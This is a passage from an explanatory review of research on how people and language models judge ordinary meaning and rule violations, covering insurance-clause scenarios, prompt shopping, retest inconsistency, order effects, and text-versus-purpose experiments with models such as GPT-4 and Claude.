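In one of the failures, a sculptor called Belinda has home insurance that covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source", such as a burst pipe. She fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17% of people said that the policy covered her. GPT-4's score was 0.85, which means it gave "covered" a probability of about 92%. The equation predicts from that score that 79% of people would say she is covered, which is 62 points too high.

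People presumably noticed that paint isn't water. But when the researchers adapted the survey for models, they added an instruction to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house is an internal source. GPT-4 may have judged that term correctly but the whole claim incorrectly. That would still be bad advice for a court, but it is a different mistake from not knowing what "water" means, and a judge could cause it by asking about the wrong word in a policy.

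### Choosing the prompt that gives the wanted answer

GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine wordings in 5 of the 138 scenarios. In each of the other 133, a lawyer for either side could try all nine, find at least one favorable answer, and quote it to the court without mentioning the rest. *Prompting from the bench* calls this "prompt shopping". Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen raised the same concern in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025).

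Waldon and colleagues got chatbots to reverse their answers about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" by making subtle changes to Newsom's prompts. They were trying to flip the answers, so the two examples don't show how often a question asked in good faith would produce a wrong answer. But a judge can unintentionally choose a prompt for the answer it gives. If she rewords the question because the first answer seems odd, and stops once the reply seems sensible, she is relying on her own intuition while attributing the result to the chatbot.

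This is a problem for Arbel and Hoffman's argument that models only need to be harder to misuse than the alternatives. Lawyers already choose favorable dictionaries, but the number of dictionaries is limited, and opposing counsel can look up the ones left out. With a model, a lawyer can keep trying new prompts and submit only the answer that helps her case. Courts could reduce the problem by having both sides agree on the wording before anyone runs the prompt, or by requiring a lawyer to submit every answer she got. Waldon and colleagues recommend using several models and prompts, recording the settings, and choosing open models that others can rerun.

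### Newer models and a different test

As of late 2026, all the models in these experiments are several generations old. *Prompting from the bench* mostly tested models with little training beyond the initial stage, to examine Newsom's premise that training on vast amounts of text is enough. Its results cast doubt on that premise, but they can't show how a current chatbot would perform.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, collected new human judgments on similar scenarios and tested GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gave fairly stable verdicts across wordings, but they still corresponded poorly to people's judgments. Stable verdicts make prompt shopping harder and also make errors harder to notice, because a judge who tries a few other wordings will keep getting the same wrong answer. Reasoning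 does not guarantee stability, however. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked commercial reasoning models which side should win a case and sometimes got different answers to an identical prompt.

Supporters also have new evidence. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein had objected that no experiment could show a model's interpretation to be correct, because nobody knows the right answers. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded by creating cases with known answers. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, typically one that sets out what happens if a certain event occurs, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%.

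The models' predictions changed when Arbel and Hoffman altered other parts of a contract, and their accuracy fell without the contract text, so the models did more than repeat standard terms. But general expectations about how deals work accounted for an estimated two-thirds of their success. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time, still more often than any group of people tested.

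### Where the two sides really disagree

The contract experiment and the insurance results are compatible because they measure different things. In the contract experiment, the correct answer is what the parties wrote, and ordinary readers found it only half the time. A model that excels at this task will therefore often disagree with ordinary readers. Such a model may help a court work out what two companies would have agreed to, but it doesn't help interpret a criminal law that is supposed to give the public fair warning.

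Engel and McAdams's results with "vehicle" are also compatible with GPT-4's errors about insurance. They asked whether 25 items fell under one famous word, and they chose a prompt for its fit to the survey. The insurance scenarios required models to apply many different clauses to unfamiliar events.

Part of the dispute is over how closely a model must match lay judgments to be useful evidence of ordinary meaning. In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), Eric Martínez compared GPT-4 with laypeople on questions from decided US cases. The model agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track the public's judgments at least as well as courts do. *Prompting from the bench* found similar results but argues that a tool that is wrong one time in six defeats its purpose.

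Martínez's comparison with courts is the more useful one, since the alternative to a model is often the judge's own fallible sense of the word. But a high overall rate is less reassuring for borderline cases, because GPT-4's agreement with the majority fell from 83% to 78% where laypeople were divided. Disputes that reach an appeals court are more likely to involve such cases.

The two sides contradict each other on stability. Arbel and Hoffman considered their models' answers to the five contract disputes consistent across 20 paraphrases, but Choi, in a stronger test, found them inconsistent across 2,000. GPT-5's more stable verdicts suggest that newer models may have narrowed the disagreement, but stability was only one of the two things Newsom needed.

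Waldon and colleagues would still let judges use chatbots to find arguments, but not to decide cases. In Belinda's case, if a chatbot's answer includes the argument that paint isn't water, the judge can check that argument against the policy herself, whatever the answer concludes about coverage.

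## How one person's verdict changes: retests and question order

GPT-4 changed some of its insurance verdicts when researchers reworded the question. People sometimes change their verdicts even when they are asked the same question again, and psychologists have measured how often.

### The same question a month later

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) measured, in one experiment, how often people disagreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. The researchers gave 30 Princeton students 540 item-category pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged to the category. The categories included furniture, sports, sciences, precious stones, weather phenomena and vehicles. About a month later, the same students judged the pairs again. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale up to 10.

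The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they kept to those answers. They disagreed about bookends and often changed their minds. In both sessions, everyone accepted the car as a vehicle and nobody accepted the apartment. According to Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, the parachute, with a typicality of 4.38, got 52% "yes" answers, and 30% of the students changed their verdict on it.

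Nine of the 30 students (30%) changed their answer. About 15 would have done so if they had all tossed a coin both times, and none would have if they had all held settled opinions. The near-even split on the parachute therefore seems to reflect both real disagreement between students and indecision by individual students. With so few students, though, the true rate of change could easily be 15% or 45%.

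Carelessness can't explain many of these changed answers, because inattentive students would also change their answers to easy questions such as "Is a dog an animal?" In a textbook passage quoted in the blog post *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, the psychologist Gregory Murphy reports that people changed 22% of their answers about middling items, but under 3% of their answers about the best examples and clear nonmembers.

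Individual reversals don't necessarily change the result of a poll. If as many students switch from "yes" to "no" on the parachute as switch the other way, a second survey will again show 52%. A judge could then rely on the percentage even though many individual answers are unstable. If she consults only her own sense of the word, no one else's switch can offset hers, and she might decide the same case differently a month later.

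### A moved threshold or a different question

In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) reanalyzed the 1978 data and found that the share of "yes" answers mostly rose with typicality, as his model of points and a threshold predicts. He explained changed answers by a threshold that moves between occasions, but the model doesn't explain why a student's threshold for "vehicle" would move over a month in which nothing relevant happened.

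Verheyen and colleagues instead kept each person's threshold fixed and made the answer itself partly a matter of chance:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ))).

Here β is the item's similarity to the category, θ is the person's threshold, and α controls how steeply the probability rises. The formula has the same shape as the one for a language model choosing between "yes" and "no", with β − θ in place of the difference in scores and α in place of 1/T. With α = 1 and independent answers in the two sessions, it gives these figures:

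| Item's distance above the threshold (β − θ) | Chance of "yes" | Chance of a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

This reproduces the retest pattern, in which changed answers were concentrated among middling items. But the formula doesn't explain why students changed their answers, because it would fit equally well whether they were guessing or picturing a different parachute each time.

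People might also change the criterion they use. Someone who thinks of sport as competition will count chess as a sport but may reject hiking. If she later thinks of sport as physical effort, she will accept hiking and reject chess. Moving the threshold can't produce that swap, because a single move can add items or remove them but not both.

To look for such swaps, Verheyen, White and Égré had 60 students at the University of Leuven judge 132 items, mostly borderline ones, twice about a month apart (*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, 2019). The items came from three ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools) and three made up for a purpose, such as "things you rescue from a burning house". The students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both rates are higher than the 12% across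 all of McCloskey and Glucksberg's pairs and the 10% in a 2006 replication, perhaps because the Leuven researchers chose mostly borderline items and also counted switches to or from "unknown".

They then used a statistical model to sort people into two groups for each category, according to which items they tended to accept. On the retest, 73% of the students landed in a different group for at least one of the six categories. But by the paper's own counts, only 67 of the 360 combinations of student and category, or 19%, involved a switch. Students usually seem to have kept their criterion while changing some of their answers.

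Someone writing a rule can settle which criterion applies by stating it, much as a speaker can clear up an ambiguity. But readers may still waver over whether hiking takes enough effort to meet it.

### Along a series from green to blue

A verdict can also depend on the cases that came just before it. Suppose 15 colored patches run from clearly green to clearly blue, in steps so small that neighboring patches look the same. A woman who names them in order has to switch from "green" to "blue" somewhere. If she tends to keep using the same word, she may call patches 1 to 9 green when she starts at the green end, and patches 15 down to 7 blue when she starts at the blue end. Patches 7, 8 and 9 then get different names depending on where she started. This persistence is called hysteresis.

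The philosopher Diana Raffman, who discusses such an experiment in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, thinks competent speakers may switch at any of several places. They have to stop saying "green" at some point, but nothing about the word or the patches makes one point correct. On her account, the switch is like suddenly seeing an ambiguous drawing the other way. Once the woman sees patch 10 as blue, she would also call patch 9 blue if she looked back at it. So she goes from green to blue without ever giving two neighboring patches different names at the same moment.

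In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley tested for hysteresis using squares that ran from green to blue and from yellow to orange. They found the opposite, with participants giving up the first color name early. In the example, the woman would call patches 7 to 9 blue on the way up and green on the way back. *Tolerance effect in categorisation with vague predicates* (2013) seems to support this result with a series of tomatoes from red to orange. Its title refers to people's supposed tolerance for tiny differences, which should keep them using the same word, but the experiment suggested a negative effect.

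Égré and his coauthors didn't find the early switch when participants matched colors instead of naming them, which suggests that it has more to do with words than with vision. If it happened because the eye adapts to a run of greens, making the next patch look bluer, it would be expected to appear in matching too. They propose that a borderline patch counts as both green and blue in a loose sense but as neither in a strict sense. A speaker who prefers the strict sense will stop saying "green" as soon as a patch is no longer clearly green. A simpler possibility is that participants anticipated the change.

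The experiments disagree about how order affects people's answers, and the explanation is unsettled. In both patterns, though, the same person gives the same patch different names depending on the direction in which they go through the series. Raffman further concludes that if colors are the properties that ordinary color words name, and people apply those words this inconsistently, then colors can't be physical or otherwise objective. Someone who thinks people simply misjudge colors near the border would not accept that inference.

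### When clear cases become rare

A concept can also widen when its clear cases become less common. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purple dots blue. Participants also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare.

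In one experiment, participants decided whether to let researchers carry out proposed studies. As unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject innocuous ones as unethical. A real ethics board might do the same and turn down a study it would have approved years earlier.

Widening a concept in this way isn't necessarily a mistake, since a society that has ended its worst abuses may have good reason to apply a stricter standard to what remains. But participants in the dot experiments widened their concept even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it, so the change doesn't look like a deliberate decision to raise standards. That evidence comes from color judgments, though, and people may have more control over their moral verdicts.

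Other researchers have extended the finding to judgments of body weight. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study in which seeing mostly thin bodies changed which women's bodies participants considered a normal weight. But rarity can also have the reverse effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a bag, people miss more targets when targets are rare and become *less* willing to call a doubtful item a target. So a content moderator who rarely sees clear hate speech won't necessarily become stricter.

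The body-weight study and the work on visual search don't bear directly on the research proposals. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a site where researchers propose studies for independent replication, describes the effect as robust but requests new data. New data seem especially warranted for the moral version.

### Is there a fixed boundary behind the answers?

The nine students who changed their answer about the parachute can't have applied the same fixed boundary for "vehicle" without error both times. The retests therefore rule out the simplest version of the view that each speaker has a fixed boundary in mind and her answers show which side of it an item falls on.

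A defender of sharp boundaries can reply that people who changed their verdicts made errors. A man judging by eye whether planks are longer than a meter will give inconsistent answers about planks close to that length, even though the meter doesn't change. The 2010 model similarly has a fixed threshold and answers that vary by chance. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't show that there is no boundary.

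Order effects are harder to explain as random errors around a fixed boundary, because such errors wouldn't depend on whether the series started with green or blue. Someone who defends a fixed boundary has to add that earlier cases bias the judgment without moving the boundary, much as a room feels warm to someone who has just come in from the snow. That is possible, but we can check the room's temperature with a thermometer, while we can only infer a speaker's boundary from the verdicts that keep changing, so a hidden boundary does little to explain how people classify things.

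The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries which we can't know. He thinks the whole community's use of a word fixes its boundary, so the boundary doesn't have to be stored in any one speaker's mind. These experiments are almost no evidence against his view, since it would lead us to expect speakers to waver near a boundary they can't know. The psychologists who run retests more often conclude that a competent speaker may answer either way without making a mistake.

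### "Yes" and "no" in models' moral verdicts

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 people in the US on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set a moral rule against the best overall outcome. In the second kind, people often prefer to do nothing, a tendency called omission bias, and the models showed this bias more strongly than people did.

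A model may answer "no" to "Should Dana report her colleague?" because of a preference for inaction or for the word "no". To separate the two, a researcher can also ask "Should Dana keep quiet?", where "no" means that she should act. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the first question 20% of the time and "yes" to the second 40% of the time. Its answers then favor reporting 20% of the time with the first wording and 60% with the second. The average of 40% indicates a mild preference for inaction, but the change in wording moved the verdict by 40 points.

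In a preregistered second study, Cheung and colleagues found such a tendency to answer "no" in every model they tested except GPT-4o, but not in the human participants. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the pattern held across prompting methods and types of dilemma. The researchers tentatively attributed it to the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, covered GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are several generations old, so current models may behave differently.

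A retest like McCloskey and Glucksberg's would miss this problem. At a temperature near zero, a model could answer "no" to the first question every month for a year and look far more consistent than any student, yet contradict that answer when asked the second question. Sampling the same question a hundred times wouldn't reveal the contradiction either. The researcher has to ask the question both ways, just as the nine wordings of the insurance questions revealed changes that repeating one wording would have missed.

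### What a model remembers from the last case

The order of cases can affect a model's verdict only if the earlier cases are in the text it receives, because answering a question doesn't normally change the model's internal settings. So a model that judges each case in a fresh session, as in the persona experiment on negligence, can't show hysteresis or a widening concept.

When someone pastes 200 posts into one conversation and asks which are hateful, the earlier posts and verdicts become part of the text the model uses to predict its next answer. After a long run of "not hateful", it may continue the pattern, or it may treat a mildly rude post as hateful because the others were so harmless. People show both effects in different tasks, so their behavior is a poor guide to which one a given model will show. Some chatbots also carry notes from one conversation to the next, so even a new conversation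 with them isn't a fresh session.

A researcher could test for order effects by giving a model the same cases in rising, falling and random order within one conversation, and then each case alone in a new conversation. Judging each case alone would provide a baseline that can't be obtained from a human participant, who can't judge the fortieth case as if she had never seen the first 39.

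## What a rule says and what it is for

A court can be certain that something is a vehicle and still doubt whether it breaks a ban on vehicles. Fuller made this point against Hart in 1958. He imagined that some citizens want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, while others think it an eyesore and appeal to the ban. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it won't run anyone over on its pedestal, so Fuller thought that the ban's purpose mattered even when the word "vehicle" clearly applied.

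Hart and Fuller argued about the nature of law, but part of their disagreement is about how people actually apply rules, which researchers can test.

### Four visits to a restaurant

In one set of cases, which Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave to both people and language models, a restaurant owner puts up a sign reading "No Dogs Permitted" to stop pets from disturbing the customers. Participants then say whether each of these visitors broke the rule:

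| Visitor | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Joe, with his unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| Bill, with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve, having dinner with colleagues | No | No |

Joe's and Steve's cases are easy. Derek's and Bill's are the informative ones, because someone who goes only by the rule's text will say that Derek broke it and Bill didn't, while someone who goes only by its purpose will say the opposite. Derek has clearly brought a dog, so the word "dog" isn't what makes him a borderline case of breaking the rule.

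With all four combinations, researchers can measure how much text and purpose each affect the answers. The weight of the text is the increase in "yes" answers when someone violates the text, averaged over cases that defeat the purpose and cases that don't. The weight of the purpose is calculated the same way.

### Who deserves a ticket

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 61 people to imagine that they had parked across a painted line in a university garage. The garage's rules forbid this to keep cars from blocking each other. One group saw a photo of the car sticking out toward a wall, where it was in nobody's way, and the other saw it sticking out into the next space. Most people in both groups called the parking illegal (87% and 93%), but only 52% of the first group thought they deserved a ticket, compared with 97% of the second.

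The gap was even larger for speeding. Among people who imagined driving at 57 miles per hour in a 55 zone, 75% called it illegal, but none thought they should get a ticket. By contrast, 88% of those who imagined driving at 87 thought they should get one. The parking experiment is the better test, because driving at 87 also exceeds the limit by much more than driving at 57.

Garcia and colleagues then tested cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflict. At an imaginary university, anyone whose car has a disabled license plate may use the disabled parking spaces. One group imagined being disabled and parking a friend's car that had no such plate. The other group imagined having the plate without being disabled.

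| | Called it illegal | Deserved a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled driver, no plate (breaks only the text) | 83% | 57% |
| Driver with a plate, not disabled (defeats only the purpose) | 23% | 33% |

Garcia and colleagues emphasize the second row, in which a third of participants would ticket a driver who had obeyed the text of the rule. More participants would ticket a driver who broke only the text than one who defeated only the purpose, but with 30 people in each group that difference may be due to chance. Nearly a quarter called the parking in the second row *illegal*, so the purpose seems to affect what people think the rule forbids as well as the penalty they think fair.

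### When the question about blame changes the answer

In experiments published in 2020, Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme de Almeida asked mostly Brazilian volunteers whether someone had broken a rule. When a restaurant banned dogs to spare its customers a nuisance, 97% said that someone with a badly behaved dog had broken the rule, 48% said so of a guide dog's owner, and 7% said so of someone with a goldfish. In a second experiment with four different rules, 62% found a violation when someone went against only the rule's wording, and 22% when someone defeated only its purpose.

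This seems to support Hart moderately, since both factors counted but the text counted more. However, the participants had also answered separate questions about the text and the purpose, and a later experiment suggests that such extra questions can affect people's judgments. In that experiment, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Without a question about moral blame, cases that broke only the text averaged 3.46 and cases that defeated only the purpose averaged 3.54. When participants also rated how blameworthy the person was, the average for text-only cases rose to 4.58, while the average for purpose-only cases barely changed, at 3.45.

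The researchers suggest that people who can express their moral opinion separately interpret the question about the rule as being about whether the person broke its text. The data fit two explanations of this. The ordinary idea of breaking a rule may have a moral part, which people leave out when they have already given their moral opinion. Or the idea may concern only the text, and people who have no other way to excuse Derek do so by denying that he broke the rule.

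In those experiments, the rule's wording clearly covered the case or clearly didn't. Struchiner and his coauthors then wrote 24 cases in which the text or the purpose was itself in doubt. In one, a law forbids sending text messages while driving, and Felipe dictates a message to his phone at the wheel and causes a serious crash. One group judged whether each person had done what the text describes, another whether he was to blame, and a third whether he had broken the rule. Across the 24 cases, verdicts on the rule correlated about equally with judgments about the text (0.55) and about blame (0.61). Hart could accept this result, because he expected people to need some idea of what the law ought to be to decide cases in the penumbra.

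In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants compared two possible vehicles at a time. One group picked the better example of a vehicle, a second picked the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and a third picked the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the sign's wording and its aim influenced which violation the second group thought worse.

### Four seconds or fifteen

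Time pressure changes the balance between text and purpose. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), showed 359 online participants short cases about eight rules, including bans on dogs in a restaurant and shoes in an apartment. Some participants had to answer within four seconds. The others couldn't answer until fifteen seconds had passed. These are the percentages who said that the person had violated the rule:

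| | Within 4 seconds | After 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks text and defeats purpose | 94 | 96 |
| Breaks only the text | 52 | 67 |
| Defeats only the purpose | 43 | 26 |
| Neither | 7 | 6 |

Answers to the easy cases hardly changed. In the hard cases, people under time pressure were more willing to excuse someone like Derek and to convict someone like Bill. Breaking the rule's text raised the share of "yes" answers by an average of 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after the delay, while the effect of the purpose fell from 39 points to 24. A later experiment with 1,204 people again found that people relied more on the text after a delay.

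Flanagan and colleagues also found that blame for the person affects verdicts. They think that people form a moral opinion of an incident almost at once and need time to set it aside in favor of the text. If so, a police officer deciding on the street will tend to go by the rule's purpose more than a judge would when reviewing the same incident months later. But besides having more time, participants in the delayed group saw the whole case again beside the question and had to explain their answer in writing. Rereading the rule or having to justify a verdict may have drawn them toward the rule's words.

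A purpose also carries more weight if readers can guess it. Another experiment used rules like "No one may wear shoes in my apartment", which a host might make to keep the floors clean or, less obviously, to reduce noise. When the purpose was hard to guess, participants rated breaking only the text as a clearer violation than defeating only the purpose, at about 3.3 versus 2.6 on a four-point scale. When the purpose was obvious, the order reversed, with about 2.6 for breaking only the text and 2.8 for defeating only the purpose. Whether the visitor in the story actually knew the purpose made no detectable difference. People seem to hold her to what she could have worked out from the rule, which fits the idea that rules should give fair warning.

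### New stories for the models

In earlier versions of these experiments, language models gave answers much like people's, but the vignettes were already online when developers trained the models. The models might therefore have been repeating published results, as GPT-3.5 may have done with Tobia's vehicle survey.

To test this objection, Nunes and colleagues wrote a new version of each vignette. In the new restaurant, Vicky brings a noisy dog, Louis a well-behaved service dog and Paula a squawking parrot, while Josh has lunch with a friend. The first of their five experiments compared 115 new human participants with four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. None of the models had training data from after May 2024, and the new vignettes weren't online by then. Each participant, and each of 240 runs per model, judged either the old or the new vignettes, which covered four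 rules and all four combinations of text and purpose. They rated how much they agreed that the person had broken the rule on a seven-point scale.

Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings, including on the new vignettes. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a model recognizes a published story and repeats the published verdict.

The new vignettes kept the same four rules, against dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals, and Louis's service dog is almost the same case as Derek's guide dog. Legal writers have discussed some of these examples for decades, so a model could still have learned from such texts how people usually resolve these particular conflicts. That would be more than reciting, but less than the mastery of a concept that the paper's title refers to. The new restaurant cases also don't test whether a model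 can decide what counts as a dog. A harder test would use unfamiliar rules with unfamiliar aims, or rules worded as unclearly as the one Felipe may have broken.

Nunes and colleagues had predicted that the old and new vignettes would work alike, but people gave the text slightly less weight in the new ones. Breaking the text of the rule raised their agreement by 2.78 points in the new vignettes, compared with 3.08 in the old. The effect also shrank in all four models, from between 3.08 and 4.2 points to between 2.62 and 3.54. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models responded to a subtle difference between the vignettes that the researchers had missed.

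This is weaker evidence than it seems. The human shift was small and unpredicted, with a p-value of 0.036, so it may be due to chance. If it is, models that all react to the new vignettes in the same way would still have a 50% chance of shifting in the same direction as people. The models also gave the rule's purpose more weight in the new vignettes, a change the paper doesn't report for people.

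### Reversed scales and a correlation of 0.91

A model might also produce the right pattern for a superficial reason, such as a tendency to answer 6 or 7 whenever a story mentions a forbidden thing. In the second experiment, Nunes and colleagues therefore reversed the scale in half of the runs, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 meant "strongly disagree". They also used four system prompts, the general instructions that a model receives before the question. They tested Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer and mostly cheaper models of the kind that courts and agencies might use on a large scale.

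Varying the prompt and scale changed the ratings somewhat, but text and purpose still affected every model in the expected direction. For each combination of model, prompt, scale and set of vignettes, the researchers correlated the model's average ratings with people's. The median correlation was about 0.91, and the lowest, from GPT-5 Mini, was 0.775.

By then the new vignettes were online too, so this experiment alone can't rule out memorization. But the correlations were higher for the new vignettes than for the old ones, which had been public for longer. If the models had been reproducing published answers, the correlations would more likely have been higher for the old vignettes.

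Half of the cases are easy, and they contribute most of the correlation of 0.91, so a model can correlate this highly with people and still disagree with them about the hard cases. Among people who had four seconds to answer, the conviction rates were 94, 52, 43 and 7 percent. A model that swapped the rates for the two hard cases, giving 94, 43, 52 and 7, would convict Bill more often than Derek and still correlate with people at 0.98. With the delayed answers, where people distinguish the hard cases more sharply, the same swap would give a correlation of 0.66. The separate weights of text and purpose are therefore more informative. With the old vignettes, every model in the first experiment gave the text more weight than the purpose, as people did in the timed experiment.

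The models' answers also varied less than people's, even though Nunes and colleagues had tried to prevent this. For each model in the first experiment, they chose the temperature at which its spread on the old vignettes came closest to the human spread. These temperatures ranged from 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus to 1.8 for GPT-4o. The average standard deviation was 1.16 points for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, although the difference was statistically significant only for Claude and GPT-4o.

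### Telling a model to hurry

The next two experiments repeated the time-pressure study with models. After each case, the prompt included a reminder that the model had only four seconds to answer or that it must reflect for fifteen. The reminder couldn't change the amount of computation behind an answer, because a valid answer was a single number in both conditions.

The reminder did not change how much weight GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave to text and purpose. Gemini Pro classified cases that broke only the text as violations 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to reflect, close to the human rates of 52% and 67%. But its verdicts on cases that defeated only the purpose hardly changed. Claude 3 Opus also became stricter about the text when told to reflect. In cases that defeated only the purpose, it found more violations when told to reflect (24% instead of 18%), whereas people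 found fewer.

All four newer models reacted to the reminders. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human pattern, but GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave the purpose more weight when told to wait, whereas people give it less. Changing the system prompt or the answer scale often removed these effects, but not the effects of text and purpose.

Researchers can give some models real extra time by letting them write more reasoning before they answer. The last experiment tested five models available by July 2026 (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B) at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Three showed no significant change. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text less weight as its effort increased, whereas people give it more after a delay.

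Nunes and colleagues see this stability as a sign that models, like fluent speakers, can apply the concept without working through it step by step. But the experiment had only about 60 runs at each level, so it could have missed moderate changes. It also used the old vignettes, so a model that had memorized the answers might be just as stable.

### Is it better to copy the human effect or ignore it?

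Nunes and colleagues argue that the models that ignored the reminders may have shown more competence than those that reacted as people do. Someone who understands a rule should change her verdict only in response to facts that bear on whether a person broke it. Whether she has four seconds or fifteen to decide has no bearing on what Derek did. Time pressure affects people because it limits their thinking, but the reminder doesn't limit a model's thinking. A model that excuses Derek when told to hurry is therefore making a mistake in response to a limit it doesn't have.

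A model that ignored the whole story would also ignore the reminder, so the argument works only for models that also respond to text and purpose, as GPT-4o and Llama did. The researchers also strengthen the argument by having a reason, independent of the results, to expect a competent model to resemble people in one experiment and differ from them in another. Without that reason, they could count any result as a success.

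The case against the models that reacted is less convincing. In the experiment with the newer models, one system prompt read "You are a participant in a study about rule violation." A model told to play a participant with four seconds to answer could reasonably answer as a hurried person would. It would then be following its instructions, and its reaction would be weak evidence about whether it understands rules.

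The argument also assumes that haste makes people worse at applying the concept. In 2023, Flanagan and colleagues described hurried verdicts as drawing on "core competencies in moral cognition", which doesn't suggest a failure. If Fuller was right that a rule's purpose helps determine what it forbids, people who excuse Derek in four seconds may understand the rule, and delay may lead them to take its words too literally. The experiments show that verdicts change with the time people have to decide, but not which verdicts are competent.

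For some uses of a model, it doesn't matter whether hurried verdicts are mistakes. A city that wants to predict how its inspectors will enforce a dog ban during a busy lunch hour needs a model that reproduces their hurried verdicts. But if the city wants a model to decide the inspectors' cases on appeal, it has no reason to want verdicts that change because someone mentioned a time limit.

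## How blame for the person affects whether a rule was broken

When people say that Bill broke a restaurant's dog ban by bringing a naughty monkey, they may be following the ban's purpose, or they may just disapprove of Bill. These explanations are hard to separate in experiments where the rule has a decent purpose, because someone who defeats a decent purpose has usually done something bad. Flanagan and colleagues separated them by writing rules with evil purposes.

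### Rules made for bad reasons

In one example, a nuclear power plant has the rule "Access for trained personnel only". In the good version, the rule is meant to prevent accidents, and a research assistant who has forgotten his training enters the control room. In the evil version, the rule is meant to hide inhumane radiation research, and a human rights activist completes the training and enters. Both people comply with the rule's text but defeat its purpose.

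The experiment used four rules, each with a good or an evil purpose. The participants were 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland. Each student saw either only good purposes or only evil ones, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had violated the rule.

| | Good purpose | Evil purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks text and defeats purpose | 6.25 | 4.78 |
| Breaks only the text | 4.55 | 4.55 |
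| Defeats only the purpose | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Neither | 1.62 | 1.83 |

Defeating a good purpose raised agreement that the rule was broken by an average of 2.02 points. Defeating an evil one raised it by 0.35, which could be due to chance. If the students had deferred to whoever made the rule, the two increases should have been similar. Violating the rule's text added about 2.6 points in both groups. The students seem to have thought that people can break an evil rule by violating its text, but hardly by defeating its purpose.

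The students also rated whether each person had done "a bad thing", and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in verdicts between good and evil purposes. That fits the idea that disapproval leads to the verdict, but people may also think worse of someone because they believe she broke a rule. The activist is also an admirable character, so students may have been judging her rather than the rule's aim.

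### A cruel dog owner in Penfold City

The next experiment kept the rules' purposes decent and varied how blameworthy the person was. In Penfold City, citizens and tourists complain that other diners' unruly dogs ruin their meals, so officials introduce an ordinance that says "No dogs allowed in the restaurants of Penfold City". A blind customer then brings in a well-behaved guide dog. This violates the text of the ordinance but disturbs nobody. In one version the owner takes good care of the dog, and in the other the owner is cruel to it, carrying it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. The cruelty has no bearing on the ordinance, which is meant to protect diners.

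Blame affected the verdicts anyway. A group of 168 students judged cases under four rules like this one. When someone violated only the rule's text, agreement that they had broken the rule averaged 2.60 for blameless people and 4.37 for blameworthy ones. When someone defeated only the rule's purpose, as with a performer's misbehaving monkey, the averages were 3.14 and 3.49, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

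Saying that someone broke a rule can imply that she deserves punishment, so some students may have answered "no" for the caring owner to spare her, even if they thought she had broken the rule as much as the cruel owner had. To test this, Flanagan and colleagues asked 213 online participants three questions about the rule, such as whether the owner had violated the statute, and three about morality, including whether she deserved a reprimand. The story also said that the city's constitution placed no limits on the elected assembly, so that nobody would treat a harsh ordinance as invalid.

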